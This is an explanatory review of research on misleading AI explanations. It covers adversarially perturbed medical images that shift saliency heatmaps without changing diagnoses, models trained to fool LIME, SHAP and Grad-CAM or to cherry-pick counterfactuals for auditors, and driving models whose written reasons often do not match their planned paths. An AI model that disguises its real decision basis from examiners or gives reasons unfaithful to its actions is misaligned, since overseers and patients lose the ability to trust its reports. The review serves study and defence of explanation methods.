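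Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a manipulated explanation in the strict sense, since the reasons changed but the decision stayed the same. But it is very small, and its measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation would lower the score, even though doubt was the right response. The false explanations were also medically implausible, unlike those someone would write to deceive a doctor. The experiment therefore shows that bad explanations can interfere with good advice, but not how well a careful deception would work.

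The genuine explanations in this study raise another problem, because He and colleagues adjusted the attribution method to make its results agree with medical knowledge but left the dosing model unchanged. In one example, a patient's lunchtime dose had dropped from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original method showed this combination lowering the next dose, which is medically backwards, and the adjusted method showed it raising the dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the adjusted items fully correct, compared with 52.5% before, but they were judging plausibility, meaning whether the items agreed with medicine. If the dosing model really did respond the wrong way to that patient's blood sugar, the adjustment hid a fault from the doctor. The researchers were trying to make the system more useful and did not intend to mislead anyone.

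In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested which kinds of false explanation people find convincing. Without seeking clinicians, they recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 40 questions from a general knowledge test that includes medicine, with an AI's answer and explanation for each. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written a justification for each in a chosen style. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

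People said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, their average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they said they had relied on what they already knew, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Some of the most persuasive false explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might. Flattery and emotional language were generally less persuasive. People were harder to mislead on easy questions.

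The experiment measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not whether anybody made a worse decision. Every answer came with some kind of explanation, so it is unclear how much of the misplaced trust came from the explanations and how much from people not knowing the answer. Doctors know far more about their own field than these participants knew about theirs, and would probably be harder to fool. Junior clinicians fared worse in the insulin experiment, which fits with that. But people don't always apply what they know. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial surely knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and some still accepted a diagnosis from a model that had highlighted the collar bones.

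## Heatmaps changed by small alterations to a medical image

In the insulin experiment, researchers falsified explanations by rearranging what appeared on the screen. Someone can also change a heatmap by making tiny alterations to the image before the classifier receives it, without touching the display or the software. The classifier gives the same diagnosis and the heatmap method works as its designers intended, but the heatmap highlights a different part of the image.

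Let x be the image, f(x) the model's output and h(x) the heatmap. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, look for a change d to the image that meets three conditions:

- a person can hardly see the difference between x and x + d;
- f(x + d) is approximately equal to f(x), for the other possible categories as well as the winning one;
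- h(x + d) closely matches a heatmap that the attacker chose in advance.

Other researchers relax the third condition and ask only that h(x + d) be far from h(x).

### Why the heatmap can move while the diagnosis stays the same

Many image classifiers are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The network's output, plotted against the image's pixels, therefore consists of flat pieces. Within each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and those weights are the gradient. Where two pieces meet, the output is continuous but the gradient jumps. A gradient heatmap displays the weights, so it can change completely when a slight alteration moves the image from one piece to another.

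A model with two input pixels, a and b, can show the effect. Its output is f = max(10a, 10b), which depends on whichever pixel is brighter.

| a | b | Output | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 0 | 10 |

Pixel b has brightened by 0.02 and the output has risen by 1%, but all the credit has passed from a to b.

Both gradients are correct. In the first row, the output rises when a is made slightly brighter but not when b is, and in the second row the reverse is true. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) explain in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that heatmaps of real networks also correctly measure the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the sensitivity itself changes abruptly. A manipulated heatmap can therefore be faithful, in a narrow sense, to what the model did with the altered image. It misleads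 a doctor who takes it as the reason for the diagnosis in the patient's real image, or who assumes that an uncoloured area hardly mattered. For example, b gets no credit in the first row, yet the output would still have been 9.9 if a had been completely dark.

How far the credit moves depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the real one, shifts the credit for a and b just as sharply here, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10.1. SHAP, with both pixels set to zero as the reference, hardly changes, giving a and b 5.05 and 4.95 in the first row and 5.00 and 5.10 in the second. But SHAP is not safe in general, and people use approximations of it on large networks.

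Dombrowski and colleagues generalise the argument. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, the perpendicular swings round within a short distance. For a network with its joins slightly rounded off, they prove that

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ |λ| × D,

where x and y are two nearby images with the same output, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature in the area, and D is the distance from x to y along the surface. Reducing the curvature therefore limits what an attacker can do, which is the idea behind one family of defences. The distance D can also be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so images that look alike can have very different heatmaps. The proof covers gradient heatmaps only. For other methods, the evidence is experimental.

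The number of pixels also matters because, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that a unit gives equal weight to each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and that its weight vector has length 1. Each weight is then 1/224, and brightening every pixel by an invisible amount ε shifts the unit's input by 224ε. This fits with their finding that small photographs were harder to manipulate than larger ones. They also show that the alteration with the most effect on the heatmap can be at right angles to the one with the most effect on the prediction. An attacker can then change the heatmap a lot while barely changing the prediction.

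### Experiments on ordinary photographs

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs, not medical images. Ghorbani and colleagues altered 512 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels of brightness. This drastically changed the heatmaps from three attribution methods without changing the predicted label. In one case, the model still labelled the image a lorry, but the heatmap highlighted a cloud above it.

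They also tested explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a decision. After they altered a photograph of a sunflower, the model was even more confident that it was a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses. Across 200 photographs, an average of only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. Explanations based on examples did better than heatmaps in some small trials with doctors, but they may be open to the same manipulation, depending on how the software picks its examples.

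Dombrowski and colleagues went further by choosing the new heatmap themselves. They tested six heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs each, using the heatmap of a second photograph as the target. The altered images' heatmaps closely resembled the targets, while every label stayed the same and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They also produced a heatmap that spelled "this explanation was manipulated".

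Both teams needed the model's internals to work out which pixels to change, and few outsiders have access to these for a commercial medical product. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) removed that requirement in *EXIAA*. Their method uses only the model's predictions and heatmaps, and adds faint traces of a photograph from the category that the model ranks second. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, an older type of network, and ViT-B16, a transformer. They measured the effect by adding up the changes in all the heatmap's values and dividing by the total of the original values. They also measured how much random noise changed the same heatmaps. The table gives results for a mild alteration, which blended in 3% of the second photograph at a tenth of the positions that supported its category. DeepLIFT SHAP is an approximation to SHAP for neural networks.

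| Model and attribution method | Change in heatmap, designed alteration | Change in heatmap, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

The model's confidence in its answer changed by only about one percentage point. But on ResNet-18 the designed alteration was little better than noise, and with DeepLIFT SHAP and the fewest altered pixels it was worse (11.5% against 15.1%). The ResNet-18 results therefore mainly show that the heatmaps were already unstable. The method had a real advantage over noise on the transformer, but it still can't direct the heatmap to a chosen place, only scramble it, and the attacker must be able to submit other images and get their heatmaps back.

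Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a phrase. CLIP's heatmaps show which patches of the image best match the phrase. In one example, the model still answered "bench" after the alteration, but the heatmap had drifted away from the bench. The researchers measured overlap by counting the patches that ranked among the highest both before and after, and dividing by the number that did so at either time. A score of 1 means that the same patches stayed on top. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap was:

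- 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet;
- 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes;
- 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

An overlap of 0.45 means roughly 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, and 0.87 means about 93% did. The conclusion that CLIP's explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated" is therefore too strong, at least for Flickr30k.

Two other details weaken the study. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of their method that steers the heatmap, the reported overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full method. Either the steering did little or the rows of the results table are mislabelled. They also cite the small change in CLIP's probabilities, at most 0.004 in the main results, as evidence that its answers stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because cruder attacks in their own comparison reversed the answer with changes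 of 0.0014 to 0.0061. They report the answer directly for two photographs, and it stayed the same in both.

The method needs CLIP's gradients, which are easy to get because anyone can download the model. Alterations designed for one version of CLIP also had some effect on the others, with overlaps from 0.59 to 0.86. An attacker might therefore be able to use a public model to design alterations that also work on a similarly built private one.

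### A test on chest X-rays

The best test on medical images is by Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They trained two networks to recognise five findings on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. With full access to the networks, they then altered 202 X-rays to shift the heatmaps towards a square in the top right corner.

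The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who doesn't. It was 0.88 before and after the alterations for both networks and all seven heatmap methods. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the new heatmaps scored 0.32 to 0.54 against the originals and 0.65 to 0.94 against the target. The new heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the method that clinicians saw in the *JAMA* trial, were the least similar to both the target in the corner (0.65) and the originals (0.32). AUC can stay the same even if predictions for individual patients change, but in the one example that the researchers illustrate, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung stayed close to the original 58.1%. They report similar results for brain MRI scans.

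Two radiologists then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs of original and altered images, after first studying 150 labelled pairs. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right 121 times (44.8%) and the one with two years 63 times (23.3%). Guessing would give about 135 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot. The first score fits that conclusion, but the second is too far below half to be guesswork. The less experienced radiologist may have seen a difference and misjudged which image was the original, in which case the alterations weren't quite invisible. In a hospital, though, a doctor would see the altered image without the original to compare it with.

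So the effect found in photographs also occurs in X-rays, at least for an attacker who has the model. Zhang and colleagues tested a commercial prototype without access to its internals, but only to see whether they could change its diagnoses without changing its heatmaps. Nobody in these studies changed the heatmap of a commercial medical product.

### Heatmaps that shift with no attacker

In *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review of AI for heart rhythm problems in children, Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026) warn that ordinary background noise in an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a slight movement of an electrode can also shift a heatmap drastically without changing the prediction. Children fidget, so this would matter in practice, but the review gives no figures for how often it happens or how far the heatmap moves.

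In the closest measurement, which used photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly brightened or darkened each pixel by 8 levels, and fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed little, so a doctor looking for a patch of colour might notice nothing, while software that compared the top pixels would detect a large change. These numbers may not apply to noise from a scanner or a loose electrode, which has its own patterns.

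Routine image processing can also change a heatmap, and so can retraining the model. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, describes several common methods as sometimes unstable and sensitive to how software prepares the image. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) put eight heatmap methods through four tests on chest X-rays, and each method failed at least one. Most produced poorly matching heatmaps when the researchers trained the same type of network twice. A patient's heatmap could therefore change after a hospital installs an update, even if the scan and the diagnosis stay the same.

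This makes tampering harder to prove, because anyone accused can blame noise. But noise from the scanner or the patient is already in the scanner's original file, so it cannot explain a difference between that file and the version the classifier received. Routine processing can explain a difference, but an investigator can repeat that processing on the original file and check whether a difference remains.

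### Who would alter an image, and what they would gain

These are laboratory results, and none of the researchers describes a real attack on a hospital's heatmaps. A scanner typically sends images over the hospital's network to an archive, where the AI software and the radiologist's screen retrieve them. People who could alter an image on the way include the hospital's technical staff, outside maintenance contractors, and intruders who have broken into the network. Most of them would not have a copy of the classifier, so they would have to rely on a weaker method, such as the one Pesce and colleagues describe, or on a substitute model. Compressing or resizing the image afterwards might also spoil a carefully designed alteration.

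The motives researchers suggest are not very convincing. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker could send the needle to the wrong place, but only if the doctor trusted the heatmap over the scan. Babadi and Karimipour imagine a radiologist who doubts a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the heatmap's colour lies outside the lungs. In the *JAMA* trial, misplaced colour did little to make clinicians doubt the model, so this would probably seldom work.

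An attacker who wants to harm patients would do better to change the diagnosis. With full access to their own networks, Zhang and colleagues cut the AUC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the models were wrong almost every time. In one case, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung fell from 67.1% to 2%. The heatmaps stayed similar to the originals, so they gave little warning. The same approach was much weaker against the commercial prototype but still reduced the AUC by 8.6%. An attacker has to deliberately preserve the heatmap, because attacking the diagnosis can change it too. *LatAtk*, another study of altered medical images, found that heatmaps changed significantly when the researchers attacked the diagnosis, though this is a problem for the attacker only if somebody acts on the change.

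Altering only the heatmap makes more sense when the attacker needs the diagnosis to stay the same. A hospital that checks the AI's diagnoses against later test results would eventually notice a run of wrong ones, but altered heatmaps would not change the AI's measured accuracy. Similarly, an auditor who has the correct answers would notice wrong diagnoses, but could miss bad reasoning behind the AI's diagnoses if the heatmaps used to look for it were altered.

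A lawsuit is perhaps the strongest motive for altering an image to change its heatmap. By then the diagnosis is on record and changing it would be conspicuous, but an expert may run the archived image through the classifier again to see what the doctor would have seen. Suppose the AI correctly reported a tumour, but its heatmap highlighted a harmless rib and the doctor dismissed the finding. If someone later altered the archived scan so that the new heatmap highlighted the tumour, the doctor would look careless. The AI's maker would benefit, but it may not need to alter the image because it also controls the model.

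## Models built by their makers to show acceptable reasons

The maker of a medical AI system controls both the model and its explanations, and may have a motive to mislead. Suppose a company finds that its pneumonia classifier relies partly on a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Fixing this could mean collecting new data and retraining the model, while making the explanation highlight the lungs might cost much less.

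### Two models that agree on every real patient

Two models can behave identically on real patients and still have different explanations. Let a be 1 if an X-ray shows a sign of disease and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the X-ray carries the hospital's marker and 0 if not. Suppose a and b are equal for every patient in the data because only the ward that takes the sick patients adds the marker. A model that outputs 4a then gives the same results for these patients as a model that outputs 4b, although the first uses the sign of disease and the second uses the marker.

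| Case | a | b | Output of 4a | Output of 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patient with the disease | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Real patient without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign but no marker (not in the data) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Marker but no sign (not in the data) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The models score the same on any accuracy test that uses this data. But for a patient with the disease, a gradient attributes the output entirely to the sign in the 4a model and entirely to the marker in the 4b model. SHAP does the same if the reference sets both features to 0. Any model of the form wa + (4 − w)b also gives the same outputs on these patients, for any number w. With w = 2, the attribution is shared between the sign and the marker, and with w = 5, the marker appears to be evidence against the disease. A maker could therefore get almost any attribution it wanted without changing any decision in its test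 data.

Each of these attributions is faithful to its own model, and the difference between the models matters to patients. In a hospital that prints no markers, the 4b model will miss every case of the disease.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in hidden features with reference values regardless of the known features, while the conditional version uses values that fit the known features. If half the patients have the disease, the interventional version gives a sick patient's sign 2 points and the marker 0 in the 4a model, and the reverse in the 4b model. The conditional version gives each feature 1 point in both models, because anyone who knows the sign also knows the marker. A maker cannot influence the conditional scores through the model's behaviour on patients who never occur, but a doctor can't learn from those scores whether the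 model uses the sign or the marker.

Real features rarely match this perfectly, but the problem also occurs in medical data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, there were many ways to reverse one model's prediction by changing a single measurement, but none for another model with a similarly low error rate. Retraining can change SHAP scores as well as heatmaps, according to work cited in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). A maker could train several models and sell the one with the most reassuring explanations.

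### How a model can deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases made by altering inputs. Some of these cases would never occur in a hospital, such as a newborn with a long smoking history. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that software can often tell the artificial cases from real ones. A model can therefore apply one rule to real people and a harmless-looking rule to artificial cases. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless-looking rule.

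The researchers tested this on three datasets, none of them medical. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. They started with classifiers that used only race or, for the loans, only gender, then disguised each one so that it classified artificial cases by one unrelated feature.

| Data | Race or gender lost first place in LIME | Race or gender lost first place in SHAP | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
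|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise against LIME changed no decisions, but the one against SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of them. This weakens the SHAP result, because a maker who wanted to hide a fault without affecting the product would find those changes hard to accept. SHAP was also harder to deceive when the harmless rule used two features. Race then lost first place in SHAP's ranking of features in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

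A model designed to show acceptable reasons when examined with LIME did not do so when examined with SHAP, so an examiner who keeps the choice of method secret has an advantage. Examiners often can't keep it secret. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, point out that auditing agencies tend to publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does.

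The biased classifiers were also so crude that anyone who compared their decisions for Black and white defendants would have seen the bias at once, without an explanation. A medical model that relied only slightly on a hospital marker would be harder to catch this way, but the experiment did not include one. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which repeats the attack, gives a hypothetical example of a diabetes model that decides by race or gender while its explanations list ordinary health data.

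The 2021 study examined counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. Many methods search step by step from the person's own record and can stop at a nearby answer that is not the closest one. Slack and colleagues trained networks on the crime and credit data to exploit this weakness. An auditor who ran the standard search would usually find that two groups, such as men and women, needed similar changes to get a good outcome. After a tiny change to the favoured group's records (in one example, half a year in a man's age), the same search found much easier ways for that group to get a good outcome.

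In the most extreme result, the average change that a favoured community needed fell from 35.3 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. In the other seven combinations of data and method, it fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. Accuracy dropped by at most 3.3 percentage points. One method still showed a clear gap between communities with and without a Black majority, so the disguise was imperfect in places. The study is still a reason for caution about counterfactuals in medicine.

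### Networks trained to produce a misleading heatmap

Makers can also train an image classifier to produce a misleading heatmap for every image, so nobody has to alter the scans one by one. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to give correct answers while producing class activation maps (the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM) that highlighted the edges of the image instead of its contents.

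Their first task was to sort eye scans into seven categories, including real irises, printed copies and patterned contact lenses. The manipulated networks were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for networks that had learned from areas people marked. In the researchers' example, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges as intended.

Grad-CAM is vulnerable because it measures what raises the score of one category, while the network's decision depends on the gaps between scores. With two categories, the probability of the first is

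p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y₁ − y₂))),

where y₁ and y₂ are their scores. Scores of 5 and 2 give a probability of 95.3%, and so do scores of 15 and 12. If something at the edge of an image adds 10 to both scores, it has no effect on the decision. Grad-CAM still gives it credit for raising y₁.

Piland and colleagues propose a repair that applies Grad-CAM to the category's score minus the average score of all the other categories. In the example, the extra 10 cancels out. The repair needs no retraining, and on networks that haven't been manipulated, its heatmaps are almost identical to ordinary ones. To test it, the researchers took four networks trained on ImageNet photographs, trained them further to push their heatmaps to the edges, and measured how much the heatmaps of 5,000 photographs changed. A score of 0 in the table means no change. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant of Grad-CAM.

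| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| ResNet | 0.232 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Inception | 0.255 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.115 |

The repair made heatmaps much harder to manipulate on three of the networks but did not help on ConvNeXt, the newest design. The paper's description of the repaired method as "not susceptible" is therefore too strong. Without the repair, Grad-CAM++ was about as resistant as the repaired method on the same three networks, though adding the repair to it gave the best results on two of them. The study did not test networks that a maker had trained specifically to defeat the repair.

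These experiments show that a maker can separate the heatmap from the decision, but not that it can make the heatmap convincing, because one that always highlights the edges would look strange to an engineer. The experiments also used no medical images. Convincing heatmaps might be easier to produce for chest X-rays than for photographs, because the lungs are in roughly the same place in every X-ray.

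### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A maker can mislead people with a technically correct explanation, without altering the model or the image, because accepted methods may explain the same decision differently. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes three ways to exploit this. The maker can switch to another method, change the settings of its current one, or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it gives a convenient answer.

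They used ten counterfactual algorithms to find what would have to change for a model to approve an applicant it had refused a loan, and nine found an answer. One changed only the entry about the applicant's bank account, while another changed all 14 entries in the record, including sex and age. A lender could therefore control whether the explanation mentioned sex by choosing the algorithm.

Honest developers face the same choice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Goethals and colleagues, most developers settle these conflicts by rules of thumb such as personal preference. For X-rays, regulators also have no obvious best method to hold makers to. *Position* (2026) cites a comparison in which all seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM,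 did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an auditor could detect a provider cherry-picking explanations. They assume that the provider has a rule for ranking explanations, such as preferring the one that changes the fewest features. An explanation is cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under that rule. In their example, a provider tells a rejected loan applicant that she needs to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. The provider had also found that she would have got the loan if she were a man, an explanation that ranks higher under its rule because it changes one feature instead of two.

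They then simulated audits with data on people's incomes. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real record, the auditor could rerun the code and see that closer ones existed. When it claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, many explanations tied, so the auditor found no evidence of manipulation in the first 10 cases and found it in only eight of the first 100.

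That auditor had the full code and knew the provider's stated rule. With less information the task is much harder, because chance alone makes explanations vary. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair avoided sensitive features and the other did not. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them gave explanations with fewer changes on average, so it would have looked better by the usual measure of quality. A provider can also look at all the explanations first and then announce a rule that ranks its preferred one highest. Rerunning the code shows that the stated procedure produces the explanation, but not how many other procedures the provider tried and dropped. The study covers only counterfactuals, but an auditor faces the same difficulty when a maker tries six heatmap methods and mentions one.

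### When the maker and the examiner have opposed interests

Having many explanations to choose from can be useful when everybody wants the same thing, as when an engineer compares five heatmaps to find a fault. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They contrast it with an adversarial one, in which the person supplying the explanation expects the recipient to use it against them. Their main example is a bank that has refused a loan. They regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, since a company that sells a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to find it helpful.

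This seems right while the tool is in everyday use, but not when a patient has been harmed and the maker may have to pay, or when a regulator is deciding whether to allow its sale. Goethals and colleagues describe a carmaker that picks the explanation blaming a crash on human error, and a manufacturer of operating equipment that hides a flaw to avoid legal consequences. They also imagine a hospital that favours explanations pointing to expensive treatments and an insurer that favours explanations pointing to cheap ones.

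These scenarios are hypothetical. None of the studies above identifies a medical or vehicle product whose maker manipulated or cherry-picked its explanations, and the evidence that makers could do so comes from experiments, mostly on credit records, crime data and photographs. But outsiders would struggle to notice the practice, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way on emissions tests. In 2015 it admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

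Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in an adversarial context. An explanation must be true for people to use it to contest a decision, but they argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so its maker can choose among many defensible explanations. On the breast cancer data, they found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of the same type of model trained on random labels. A chart of SHAP scores may therefore not show whether a model has learned anything about cancer.

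They also argue that an examiner gains little by checking the maker's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Once she can do that, she can test its decisions directly for bias or error and ignore the explanations. Reading the source code would expose a crude disguise like the one used against LIME, but it would not show that the maker had chosen one reasonable design over another for the sake of its explanations.

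This is persuasive to a regulator who wants to know how a model behaves in general. It is less persuasive to a court, which has to decide about one patient or one crash and may want to know why the model failed in that case. An explanation can also help an examiner decide what to test. If she has never thought of hospital markers, she won't test for them, but an unmanipulated heatmap could draw her attention to them.

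Makers can also defeat direct tests that rely on artificial cases. The obvious way to tell the 4a model from the 4b model is to erase the marker from an X-ray and see whether the output changes, but a maker could build a model that recognises edited X-rays and gives the output expected of a model that ignores the marker. Real X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the marker are a safer test. To pass, the model would have to diagnose those patients correctly without the marker, and a model that can do that no longer has the fault of depending on it.

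## Driving models whose stated reasons do not match their manoeuvres

In several studies from 2026, researchers found that the path a driving model planned depended little on the reason it had just written, and sometimes contradicted it. The mismatch appeared in models trained in the ordinary way, without anyone manipulating their explanations.

### From heatmaps to written reasons

Engineers want explanations of driving decisions so they can debug the system, passengers so they can trust it, and crash investigators so they can work out what happened. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a case in which an explanation could have helped. Security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and sped up. A message that the car was accelerating because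 the limit was 85 mph would have told the person inside what had gone wrong.

Early explanations of driving models were mostly visual. Researchers trained networks to turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, then used heatmaps to find which parts of the picture influenced the steering. But a heatmap that highlights a parked van doesn't show whether the car is slowing down for it or steering round it.

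Sentences can make that distinction, and some systems get them from a separate language model that processes the video and answers questions about it. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested one such model on six short driving clips. In one clip, a car was turning right, but when the researchers asked why it was turning left, the model answered that it was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another, a car drove through a red light, and the model said the light had turned green. The researchers chose some of their questions to trip the model up, so the clips don't show how often it would fail in normal use. But any explanation based only on the video is a guess about why the car acted.

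Newer driving models write a reason before planning the path, so the text can at least influence the plan. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA survey 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They see the main advantage of written reasons as that people can easily read them and compare them with traffic rules. They also warn that text may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the system produced the path.

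### Changing the reason and watching the path

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested whether the reason a driving model states affects the path it plans. The models were AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers kept the camera images the same, edited the reason each model had written, and had the model plan again from the edited text. For example, they changed a reason for nudging left round a truck into a reason for nudging right. The scenes came from two collections of real driving, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes).

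A model's path may shift slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path).

Here D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres.

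To judge whether such a number is large, they also blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. It moved 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, depending on the model and dataset. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance.

| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Text replaced by filler | Text deleted |
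|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Rewriting the decision given to Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest effect of any change of meaning, at 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. It moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, and the end of the path by about 2.1 metres. By comparison, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres in six seconds, but only about 32 if it brakes steadily to a stop at 3 m/s². Many of the rewritten decisions were gentler than a full stop, so 2.1 metres is not negligible, but it is still a small response to a reversed decision.

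AutoVLA and ORION were more sensitive to the presence of normal text than to its meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. This may be partly because its planner works from an internal summary instead of using the text directly.

The edited reasons in this test contradicted the images, so a weak response to them doesn't prove that the original, true reasons had no influence. A model should ignore a statement that the road is clear when the image shows a pedestrian. This limitation matters little for Alpamayo-1.5, because deleting its reason moved the path hardly more than rewording it did, so the model could plan almost the same path without the reason. It matters more for AutoVLA, whose path did change when the text was deleted.

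### Removing the object that the model named

In their other intervention, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the text. They erased the object named in the model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They dropped cases where a visible trace remained, such as the glow of a tail light. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

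The models' new reasons consistently stopped citing the removed object, so the text does reflect what the cameras show. But the planned path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned about the same path as before. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

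They also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths, using only scenes in which the model had written that it would move left or right.

| Model and dataset | Scenes in which the path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |

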